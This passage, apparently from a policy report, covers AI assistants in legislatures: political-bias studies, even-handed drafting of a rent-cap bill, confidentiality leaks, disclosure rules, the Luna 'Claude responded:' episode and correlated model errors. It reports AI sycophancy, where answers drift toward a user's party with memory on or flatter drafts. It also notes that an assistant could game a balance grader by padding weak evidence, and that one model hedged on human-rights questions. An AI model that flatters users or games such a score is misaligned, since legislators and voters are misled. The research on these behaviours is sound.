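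OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. The total presumably includes a vast number of recipes and computer programs, so we can infer very little from this estimate about political work.

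The two companies test different tasks. OpenAI's ideal answer stays objective even when the question is partisan, which is right for an aide who wants to understand immigration law. Its test doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault when the user has asked for it, so it is a poor measure of how well ChatGPT writes speeches for each party. Anthropic's paired requests are closer to what a legislature needs, but each is a single short request, and staff usually revise a draft several times.

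### How slanted the current models are

Another way to measure slant is to ask readers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that almost every model leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans.

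Democrats saw the lean too, which is telling because they had little reason to complain about it. But readers may call an accurate answer slanted because it suits one party, and asking more readers can't settle whether it is accurate.

The models in that study are old now, and the evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Before Sweden's election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The texts usually fell near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception and differed sharply on migration, crime and gender. GPT mostly produced balanced texts, which are less helpful to a member who has asked for an opinion piece.

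The models looked far more partisan in an October 2026 study, in which researchers told Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races without hedging. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface and that ChatGPT behaves differently.

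OpenAI seems to have a point. Days later, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) examined answers that people got in their own ChatGPT accounts and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A forced choice also shows the direction of a preference much better than its strength, because a model with a very slight preference might pick the same party nearly every time.

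Other results also depend on the scoring. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots in 2026 and found Gemini largely unbiased. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* rescored the same answers under a stricter criterion, which counted a preference for one side even when an answer presented both. Under that criterion, Gemini and Claude often showed some preference for centre-left views. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight smaller models a political quiz under 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the results varied considerably across the combinations.

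A model that looks moderate overall may be far from moderate on the subject a committee cares about. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' average lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics offset each other. If a model gives left-wing answers on farming and right-wing answers on policing, that balance does not help an agriculture committee. A chamber should therefore test its assistant separately on each committee's subjects, using the tasks its staff give it.

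### When the evidence favours one side

An assistant can treat two offices identically and still serve one of them better. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well ten models predict the words in parties' texts, using datasets that cover 37 languages. The models were worse at predicting texts from far-right and nationalist parties than those from social-democratic ones. This matters in practice because worse prediction was correlated with worse translation. Post-training hardly changed the gap between parties, so the cause is probably in the text the models first learned from.

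A nationalist and a social democrat could therefore give the same instructions for translating an amendment, and the nationalist would tend to get a worse translation. To give them equal results, the provider would have to put extra work into nationalist texts. That would be unequal treatment, but a chamber that promises every member a working translation should insist on the extra work.

Serving both sides equally is harder when the task involves facts than when it is translation. If nine good studies favour one side of a debate and one favours the other, an honest assistant will write a speech with more evidence for the first side. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers have similar "strength of evidence", so it could give such a pair a lower score. The assistant could raise the score by padding the weaker case with poor studies or leaving good ones out of the stronger case,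 but either would be worse than the imbalance. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, and that presenting all sides as equal can mislead people about which claims are credible.

Too much balance produces absurd answers. In tests in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 69% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights by presenting several viewpoints, and avoided another 17%. That model is long obsolete, but any provider that penalises one-sidedness too heavily could produce the same behaviour.

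The assistant should put equal effort into its work for both offices, though it can't guarantee them equally good cases. It should search as hard for one side's best evidence as for the other's, check both sides' claims to the same standard, and write with the same conviction for each.

Someone still has to decide which claims count as facts, and Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible even in principle. The point halfway between left and right is a political position, and the tolerance and civility that neutral institutions rely on are values too. Even a model that is neutral on average would give some biased answers because of random variation. The US government's order that federal agencies buy ideologically neutral models faces the same problem. But this doesn't excuse providers from trying to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought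 neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and an assistant that writes a full speech for one party and an outline for the other is clearly less neutral than it could be.

### One rent bill, two offices

A bill might cap yearly rent increases at 5% in buildings more than 15 years old. Research on rent control generally finds that it helps tenants stay in their homes and reduces the number of homes for rent. The sponsor's office and an opponent's office might each ask the same assistant for a three-minute speech, an amendment and the best objections to its own position.

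The assistant should write the sponsor a speech about people who have to leave their neighbourhood, built around a real local family if her office supplies one. Her amendment keeps the cap in force when a new tenant moves in, so landlords gain nothing by pushing people out. Before drafting it, the assistant should ask her whether a landlord who renovates may charge more, because that is a political choice. The private objections are that some owners will sell their flats instead of letting them, that the cap helps rich tenants as much as poor ones, and that cautious landlords may start raising the rent by the full 5% every year.

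The opponent should get an equally forceful speech about how people looking for a home will find fewer available. His amendment exempts landlords who own up to four flats, so the assistant should ask whether a company with ten subsidiaries that each own four flats counts as ten small landlords. It should also tell him that a tenant with children at the local school can't easily move when the rent rises by a fifth, that the bill doesn't apply to new buildings, and that his exemption might cover most of the flats in some towns.

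Each office also asks the assistant to write something false. The sponsor wants to state that no evidence links rent caps to a smaller supply of homes, and the opponent wants to state that the bill caps rents in new buildings. The assistant should decline both requests and offer the closest honest alternatives. The sponsor can point out that the bill exempts new buildings to protect construction. The opponent can argue that investors may expect a later law to remove the exemption.

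Suppose the assistant does nearly all of this well but slips a paragraph sympathetic to tenants into the opponent's speech, with nothing comparable in the sponsor's. Using Anthropic's criteria and the hedging scale from 1 to 5 in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a reviewer might score the pair like this:

| What the reviewer checks | Sponsor | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
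| Refusals | None; one false sentence replaced | None; one false sentence replaced | Pass |
| Evidence in the speech | Two good studies | Four good studies | Pass, if a search finds no more for the sponsor |
| Hedging in the speech | 1 | 3 | Fail, by two points against the opponent |
| Amendment | Works; useful question asked | Works; useful question asked | Pass |
| Private objections | Three serious ones | Three serious ones | Pass |

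A stricter reviewer might also fail the pair on evidence, while a program that counted only words and refusals might pass everything. One pair proves little, since the same model might put the unwanted paragraph in the sponsor's speech tomorrow, so the reviewer should send each request perhaps twenty times. If an unwanted paragraph appears in fifteen of the opponent's speeches and four of the sponsor's, the assistant has a slant on rent control.

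Reviewers need to interpret the corrections with similar care. If only the sponsor had asked for a false sentence, the assistant would have corrected only the sponsor, and a reviewer who merely counted corrections would wrongly conclude that the assistant was biased.

### Keeping rivals' secrets

Each office has now told the same assistant where it thinks its case is weak. Human institutions that serve opposed parties have firm rules about keeping each side's confidences. When the governing party changes in Britain, the new ministers normally can't see the previous government's papers. Before an election, senior civil servants may hold talks with the opposition about its plans, and they don't tell ministers what they heard.

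A model doesn't by itself carry text from one conversation into another, so a leak needs some other route, such as memory. ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations to shape later answers, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything, as Algorithms+Elections Project explains. An aide who uses a personal account and then takes a job with another member will bring those memories along. Connected files are a second route. Copilot can search documents that its user has permission to open, so a folder shared too widely by mistake can turn up in an answer even if nobody would have found it by browsing. My Intelligent Assistant, the agent planned for the House, is supposed to connect to data throughout the chamber, so mistakes in permissions would matter even more there. A provider could also train a later model on what offices type, unless the contract forbids it.

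A chamber can easily test for such leaks. Its technicians could put a policy with an invented name in one office's files and conversations, then ask the assistant about it from a rival office's account. This would detect a leaked document, though it might miss a vaguer hint.

Some strategy will become known even if nothing leaks. The sponsor can ask the assistant to write her opponent's speech, and if it gives most people the same few objections, she'll see much of what he is going to use. No security rule can prevent this. He can do the same to her, so it isn't unfair, but it gives an advantage to whichever office thinks of it. The best defence is material the assistant doesn't have, such as a letter from a landlord in his district.

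### Flattering everyone equally

An assistant could keep every secret and score perfectly on paired requests while telling both offices that their drafts are excellent regardless of quality, because the paired requests measure whether it treats the offices similarly. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the merits, therefore needs a separate test.

Providers have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy, because people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) warns that machines that optimize for something like engagement may change people's beliefs as a side effect. OpenAI's test does penalize one form of sycophancy, in which the model adopts and amplifies the user's political stance. This was one of the three most common faults when OpenAI's models showed bias, though GPT-5 did better than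 earlier models.

The best current evidence on political sycophancy comes from an audit of ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers had 160 people in five states send the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

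That is a tiny shift, and the results are preliminary. Some individual answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a perfectly balanced answer with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and got the most pro-Democratic rating possible. ChatGPT's answers vary regardless of memory, so a single case could be chance.

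The effect might well be larger in a legislator's office. Most people in the audit presumably use ChatGPT for many purposes, while an office's assistant may have hundreds of partisan drafts in its memory, from which it could easily infer what the office wants to hear. Nobody seems to have run the same audit on legislative accounts, although it would require only a browser extension and some willing staff.

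Flattery would harm a legislature in two ways. If the assistant told the sponsor that her rent cap has no serious drawbacks and told the opponent that tenants would barely miss it, neither would have much reason to look for a compromise, such as a cap with help for landlords who keep renting out their properties. Both would also enter the debate with weak arguments that a frank colleague would have caught.

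An office can check in ten minutes whether its assistant criticizes a draft differently when told that the other party wrote it. The office gives the assistant one of its own drafts and asks for criticism, then opens a new conversation with memory off, presents the same draft as the other party's, and asks again. If the assistant finds two faults the first time and seven the second, the office should fix all seven.

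## Who answers for law written with AI

On 24 June 2026, the House Rules Committee's website displayed a defence-bill summary in which Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had left a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded:". Luna wrote on X that most staff use AI and that she had told hers to double-check. She then edited the post to say her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar (Griffing, *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI*, 2026).

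According to *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* (Houghtaling, 2026), Luna also insisted that "NO legislation is ever drafted with AI", because the House's own lawyers write all bill text and may not use it. On camera, she added that submitting AI-written legislation is "actually not legal". Both claims were wrong. The Washington Post found that the law and House rules both allow an office to have AI write legislative material. Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a measure written by AI as early as January 2023, according to the Committee on House Administration.

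Luna's account of her own amendment may still be true. According to the garbled line, the amendment was identical to H.R. 100 from the previous Congress. The House numbers its bills in order, so if the two texts do match, somebody probably wrote the text in January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. Even the story about spelling is possible, because a chatbot that corrects a paragraph usually returns the whole paragraph. But Luna later told the Post that there was nothing illegal about her staffer "doing a summary", which sounds like more than a spelling check. The summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* now reads normally, and a voter who looks it up can't tell how the office wrote it.

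Legislators answer to voters for what they propose. Their offices answer to the chamber for following its rules, and the provider answers to the legislature, if at all, for how the assistant behaves. Luna's case was easy on all three counts. Her voters can ask her why she wants the amendment, her office broke no House rule, and Anthropic had little to answer for because the mistake was in the copying. Holding anyone to account is much harder when the chatbot's name isn't in the text.

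### Rules that few staff know

The House adopted its AI policy in 2024 and is supposed to review it every year. According to the Post, current guidance forbids staff from using AI to finalize legislation, make personnel decisions or generate deepfakes, and from giving a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' information. Staff can therefore use an assistant to help write a bill, but a person has to finish it. They can also have it draft a reply to a constituent if they don't identify the constituent.

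A staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools, be fired, or even be fined or imprisoned. But nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. The House's administrative office wouldn't comment on enforcement, so some cases may have stayed private, but there can't have been many well-known ones.

The ban on finalizing legislation with AI would be difficult to enforce even if everybody knew about it. A staffer who skims an AI draft and files it can say that a human made the final decision. The House also depends largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, which is hard to do if they don't know the rules.

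This is partly because members like to run their own offices. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told Tews that the chambers' IT departments avoid telling offices exactly how to use the tools so that each member can decide. An office that wants Copilot is supposed to have its own written policy, but it is unclear how many do.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has one of the stricter policies. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. They must take training, and the office holds unannounced spot checks. The checks are probably the most useful part, since they don't depend on staff admitting violations. The term "final products" is vague, though. If an AI assistant writes a speech and an aide changes a third of it, Slotkin's office has to decide whether the aide broke the rule.

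*Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, makes individuals responsible for whatever they "produce, use, and sign-off on". It also forbids entering draft legislation that isn't yet public into AI tools. Under that rule, the Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot would probably have to stop, and so would many of the staffers who send AI drafts to the House's lawyers. An office that copied the template without adapting it could easily end up with a rule everybody ignores.

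### What other parliaments ask of members

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of national parliaments, published guidelines in 2024 that go further than the House on openness. The IPU recommends that parliaments "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", as quoted by Suvanto and colleagues. A companion document says members have a responsibility to communicate openly about their use of AI. No parliament has to follow these recommendations.

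Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to disclose when they use AI for their work, but members have no such duty for speeches or amendments, according to Kitson. A binding rule for members might require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which its Committee on Constitutional Affairs would have to consider first.

On 4 November 2026 Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, told members that they must remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions. She said that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). She also wants the Parliament to be open about its use of AI so that citizens can hold their representatives to account. Eight days later members voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that AI should not replace human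 political responsibility (The Brussels Times, 2026, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

Few people would disagree with either statement, and neither changes much by itself, because members were already responsible for their amendments. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a case in which an AI tool gave a member incorrect legal advice and legal experts spent two days showing that it was wrong. The member was responsible for the mistake, but other people had to correct it. Responsibility would mean more if, say, a committee chair could send back any amendment that cites a nonexistent law and make its author fix it before the deadline.

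| Rules | Who must follow them | Main demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives policy | House offices and staff | A human must finalize legislation; no constituents' data | Yes, but no known discipline |
| Slotkin's office policy | Her staff | No AI-generated speeches or other final products | Yes, with spot checks |
| IPU guidelines | Parliaments that choose to | Label documents with the tool and version | No |
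| European Parliament, since 2024 | Staff | Disclose use of AI | Yes |
| European Parliament, in preparation | Members | Be open, check the output, protect confidential files | Probably not without a rule change |
| UK government's AI Playbook | Officials | Be open with the public about AI | No |

No parliament seems to have a binding rule requiring elected members to disclose their use of AI in speeches or amendments. Members write their own rules and have little reason to adopt one that would mostly embarrass them.

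The British case suggests that recommendations alone achieve little. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) points out that the Playbook doesn't cover MPs. But the British texts that Suvanto's team studied were ministers' statements, and the Playbook does cover many of the officials who probably drafted them. The team still found no text that disclosed AI use.

### What a label tells a voter

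Voters can't easily tell whether AI helped write a law, so a label would at least give them that information. In the studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite, people were typically only slightly better than chance at recognizing text from a language model.

How much voters learn from an AI disclosure label depends on what triggers it. Suppose that out of every ten speeches, an assistant corrects the spelling in nine and writes the tenth from a one-line request. If the rule requires an "AI-assisted" label whenever AI was used, all ten speeches get it. A voter who sees the label still has a one-in-ten chance of reading a speech written by AI, the same as without the label. As more offices build assistants into their word processors, routine labels will become so common that voters learn almost nothing from them.

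Naming the tool and version, as the IPU recommends, wouldn't help most voters either. It would help researchers much more, because the detector that Suvanto and colleagues built can't identify which model wrote a text. If researchers knew the model, they could check whether speeches written with it contain the same arguments or mistakes.

The House has already produced a better label, one that shows what the AI did and at what stage. Alder reported in *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* that a congressional panel explained in a footnote to its AI guardrails that humans had written the early drafts, an AI tool had then helped make the text clearer and shorter, and humans had done the later reviews. Adding the tool's name and version would make the label useful to researchers too.

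Legislators who label their AI-assisted work may lose votes. Suvanto and colleagues report that nearly half of British respondents to a survey by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) didn't support parliamentarians using AI assistants. The rest supported it or had no firm view, and people who object to an assistant deciding how to vote may not mind one that corrects punctuation. But a member who reads the result has a reason not to disclose using AI. If labels are voluntary, they will come mostly from scrupulous offices, and voters could wrongly conclude that those offices use AI the most.

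In early 2023, some members were eager to disclose that they had used AI. Lieu announced that AI had written his measure, and Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read an AI-generated speech on the House floor after he and his team had edited it several times. Members could still get publicity then for being first, but those who disclose now get mainly criticism.

A chamber could make labels compulsory and enforce the rule with a detector, but detectors are risky as evidence against an individual. Even the one built for parliamentary texts sometimes flags paragraphs that a human wrote. Suvanto and colleagues also cite work suggesting that detectors in general are biased against people writing in a second language, which would be a serious problem in the European Parliament, where many members do so every day. A clerk could reasonably respond to a flag by asking an office how it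 wrote the text, but a flag shouldn't be enough to punish anyone.

Congress may soon have to decide how much disclosure about AI it expects from others. Six days before Luna's summary went viral, Representative Sara Jacobs of California had a draft amendment to the same defence bill that would make the Pentagon say whether and how it used generative AI in any report or briefing to Congress (Jacobs (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This is sensible, since a committee would read a briefing differently if it knew that no analyst had written it. Voters could say the same about a floor speech, but House guidance, as the Post describes it, contains no similar disclosure provision for members.

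### Keeping the prompts

A record of what the office typed would be far more informative than any label. "Write an amendment that makes the border mission a named operation" and "suggest an amendment about the border that will get attention" might produce the same text, but the office chose the policy only in the first case. A record would also show whether the assistant warned of a problem and the office filed the text anyway.

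Some officials' conversations with ChatGPT have already become public. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom-of-information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used public-records requests to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from two cities in Washington State, Everett and Bellingham. In each case the public body accepted that it had to release at least some of the conversations.

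These decisions don't give the public access to the logs of most national legislators. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. Britain's act applies to the House of Commons as an institution but not to individual MPs, so requesters could obtain Kyle's questions because he was a minister, and probably couldn't have if he had asked them as a backbencher.

There are good reasons to keep a legislator's drafts private. A member who is thinking of breaking with the party needs to explore the idea before the whips hear of it. If every prompt became public, offices would also stop asking for the best objections to their own bills, which are among the most valuable things an assistant can provide. Staff who wanted privacy would move to personal accounts, where the chamber would have no record and no protection for the data.

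The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also stops courts and prosecutors from questioning members of Congress about their legislative work, and the Supreme Court extended this protection to their aides in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). But the clause only covers questioning "in any other Place", so each chamber can still question its own members.

A chamber could therefore require offices to keep their prompts for, say, two years, without publishing them. Its ethics committee could open a record when there was specific evidence of a breach, such as a fabricated quotation or a leak of constituents' data. Published documents would carry only a short note like the House panel's footnote. Voters would learn less than they would from full disclosure, but offices could still deliberate in private. Members of both parties on the committee would need to agree before it opened a record,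 or the majority could use the power to read the opposition's plans.

### One error in two hundred offices

All these rules treat each office separately. Suppose 200 offices ask the same assistant to define "state" for a grant programme, and it leaves out the District of Columbia and tribal nations every time. Each office has made one small mistake. Its voters may never hear of it. If they do, the member can correct the line and apologize, but nobody has to explain why a whole chamber nearly left out the same people.

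The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. A shared assistant makes this worse because the officials in Thompson's account usually know they are working on the same thing, while an aide who asks the assistant about a definition cannot tell that 199 others got the same answer.

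Reporters who traced copied state bills to model legislation could ask the groups that wrote it to defend it. When an AI assistant spreads an error across bills, the wording varies, so comparing the texts may not reveal their common source. There may also be no author who intended the result.

It's fair to hold people responsible for what they could have checked. Luna's staffer could have noticed the time-stamp, and any office can look up whether a law exists. But an office can't see what other offices were told, or that the model behind Copilot changed last week. It makes little sense to hold a member responsible for those things, which someone else can see.

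### Duties for the administration and the provider

The chamber's administration is best placed to answer for a mistake that the assistant repeats across offices. It chooses the common assistant, manages the contract and can check for problems across offices. In the House it also answers to elected members, because the Committee on House Administration oversees the Chief Administrative Officer. Voters could then blame the committee's members if the assistant kept making the same mistake and nobody acted.

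The House already has a policy to build on. It requires an inventory of AI uses to be maintained, according to another report by the Committee on House Administration. The public part has so far been uneven in detail. The committee's list from the end of 2024 mentions that the Smithsonian uses AI on bird calls and leaf shapes, but it lists members' offices only as "Varied Member, Committee, and Leadership Use Cases".

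A more useful inventory would record which model and version each approved assistant was running, and when that changed. Outsiders can't reconstruct this from spending records. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found no identifiable payments for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot in the Senate data it examined, though the Senate has approved two of the three. The inventory wouldn't reveal what a particular member had asked.

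The administration also needs a place for staff to report errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) records the Luna case, but outsiders compiled that entry from two news stories, and the press is unlikely to report a bad definition that an office quietly fixed.

Even a low rate of reporting could reveal the problem. Suppose that one in ten of the 200 offices notices the faulty definition, and that each of those 20 has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 88%, and the chance of at least two, enough to suggest a pattern, is 61%. If each had a 30% chance of reporting, two or more reports would be almost certain. The administration could then warn the other offices.

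Staff won't report mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by letting pilots send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. A legislature could similarly keep error reports separate from discipline, except when someone deliberately broke a rule.

Providers should answer for what only they know. Their most basic duty is to tell the chamber before a model changes, and the administration should pass that notice to every office. A staffer who tested the assistant on tax law in May should know if it is running on a different model in July. Providers should also report faults they discover themselves, for example if a model regularly confuses tax credits with deductions, without waiting for a legislature to notice.

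Deciding who should trace a reported error is harder. The provider may be able to search its records for every office that received the wrong definition, but few legislators would want a company they regulate searching their conversations. The chamber's administration could instead search records it controls and tell each affected office privately. That would require a contract that lets the chamber keep the logs, and strict limits on who may search them and for what purpose.

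Providers could also put a watermark in their text, a hidden statistical pattern that a program can detect. Suvanto and colleagues describe this as one of the main ways to detect AI text, though it depends on the provider's cooperation. A watermark would let a chamber estimate how much of its text came from a particular assistant without relying on anyone's honesty. Like a crude label, it might not distinguish a paragraph the assistant corrected from one it wrote, and heavy editing could remove it.

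Somebody independent should check that the provider and the administration are doing all this. The House inspector general, who took part in the Committee on House Administration's 2024 discussion of AI guardrails, would be a natural choice. An auditor would need to test the assistant from ordinary accounts, read the system prompt and see the log of model changes. Both parties should get the full findings, because the majority controls the committee that chose the assistant and may be reluctant to publicize the assistant's faults.

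Providers will object that system prompts are trade secrets, and that publishing them could help people get around the safeguards. Those are reasons to let an auditor read the prompts in confidence, but not good reasons to refuse a legislature altogether, especially when the assistant helps to write the law.

Some errors will surface only after a bill becomes law. By then, a corrected answer from the assistant won't help the people the law left out. Only the legislature can amend the law, so the warning should go to the committee that handled the bill as well as to the offices that used the assistant.

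## Whether several models would restore variety

A chamber that depends on one model can buy a second from another company, which gives it an alternative if the first is changed or withdrawn. But the second model widens debate only if its answers differ from the first's, and models from rival companies often give similar answers.

### The European Parliament's menu

The European Parliament's EPGenAI Hub is the clearest example of a legislature deliberately offering several models. Stanciuc reported that the Parliament was testing it in July 2026 and could begin the rollout "as early as September". Nobody seems to have reported a launch since, so the Hub may still be in testing.

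The test version offers five options from four companies, three of them American. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (2026) lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and Mistral Small from France. Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Hub reaches ChatGPT and Claude through outside servers, according to *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* in Slovenia's Monitor.

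This difference matters for security. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reported that the Parliament had temporarily switched off the built-in AI features on members' official devices because its technicians couldn't guarantee where the data would end up. If the Parliament runs Llama on its own machines, a draft regulation typed into it can stay on those machines. The same draft typed into ChatGPT goes to an outside server, so the Parliament has to rely on a contract to protect it. The open-weight models would also keep working if the US government ordered American companies to cut off foreigners, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

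The Hub therefore gives any one provider less power than a single subscription would, but its effect on variety depends on which models people choose. If nearly everyone picks ChatGPT out of habit, the other four options will hardly change what the Parliament hears. ChatGPT and GPT-OSS also come from the same company.

### How much a second model adds

The best measurement of the difference between models comes from *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The team started with 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, each of which about three volunteers had answered. It put every request to 23 open-weight models 50 times, then used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

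Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. Switching models therefore closes a little over half the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. Each of the eight exceptions included at least one of two tiny models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

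These averages give a rough idea of how much variety a chamber would gain by splitting its offices among several models. If *p* is the chance that two randomly chosen offices use the same model, the average similarity between offices is 0.750 + 0.107*p*.

| How the offices are split | Average similarity | Share of the gap with people closed |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 0.857 | 0% |
| Two models, 80% and 20% | 0.823 | 17% |
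| Two models, evenly | 0.804 | 27% |
| Three models, evenly | 0.786 | 36% |
| Four models, evenly | 0.777 | 40% |
| A different model in every office | 0.750 | 54% |

Adding a second model gives a chamber half the variety it could gain from adding any number of models, as long as half the offices actually use it. After the third model, the chamber pays for each additional contract but gains very little variety.

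The calculation assumes that every office sends the same bare request. Offices that paste in their own letters and figures will get more varied answers, whichever model they use. Davey and colleagues also tested no commercial models, and Mistral was the only one of the Hub's four suppliers whose models they included. Mistral's models were among the more varied, which is encouraging for a European platform.

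The models may have looked more alike than they are because their answers were about four times as long as people's. When the team cut the answers to 500 characters, the gap between one model and people barely changed, but the team didn't repeat that check for different models.

The sameness was worse in languages that the models handle well. The gap between models and people was smallest in Basque, which the models translated into poorly, and answers in Basque from different models were less alike than people's. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that legislators who work in smaller languages could lose variety as the models improve.

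### Oak, hammer, serendipity

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problems of embeddings by asking models for single words. The first version, published in July 2026, covered 44 models, and by October the census covered 105 from more than twenty companies and laboratories. Each model got 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each.

Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, and rose 92% for flowers. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In an older survey, mostly of American students, only 31% of people named oak first. Across 20 categories in both studies, the most popular answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people.

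A model that avoids the most popular answer doesn't necessarily add much variety. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of them said mustard. Claude Fable 5 is unusual in naming gouda when asked for a cheese, but it gave that answer all eight times. If a chamber split its offices between Fable and a model that always says cheddar, the offices would get only two different answers.

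*Argument Collapse* found much the same with essays, where five models together still missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. Essays are a closer comparison to legislative work than naming a tree, since a model that usually names the same tree might still give many different arguments against a fishing quota.

People's answers were clearly more alike than the models' in only one of the 20 categories, countries. 66% of the people named the United States, because they lived there. The models named it in two of 820 answers and otherwise gave a range of countries such as Japan, France and Canada. Students in Belgium would presumably have named Belgium. A legislature also gets much of its variety from members who come from different places, and buying another model doesn't provide that.

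### Mistakes that rival models share

A second model could still catch some of the first one's errors, but it will miss any they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one data set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although according to the paper they had no known public connection. A chamber that buys from two companies can't be sure the models are very different.

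The problem also appears in law. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

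The study attributes the poor result to shared errors, but part of it must also come from letting fourteen weaker models outvote the best one. Whatever the cause, a legislative drafter shouldn't settle a legal question by taking a majority vote among chatbots.

Comparing several models is more useful for finding disagreements than for taking a majority vote. If two models each misread one clause in ten and share half of those mistakes, a staffer who looks up every clause on which they disagree will catch half of the first model's errors. That makes the check well worth doing, but a staffer who treats agreement as proof will miss the other half.

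Choosing a second model from a different maker may not restore variety. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared checkers from two families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The larger Qwen model's errors were more like the Gemma model's than like the smaller Qwen model's. The most useful pairing combined a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with one that was decisive. The experiment covered only six arrangements, so these results are only suggestive.

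*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models chosen for their measured differences with other panels of similar ability, and the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The gain was sometimes tiny, at about 0.2 fewer wrong answers per hundred on one test, but it was 4.3 per hundred on the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the diverse panels also gave slightly fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered. A legislative office should usually welcome that trade, because staff who get no answer know to ask a lawyer.

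When a chamber buys another model, it could test the candidate models on a few hundred old drafting questions with known answers, then pick a good one that makes different mistakes from the model it already has.

### Why models trained apart end up alike

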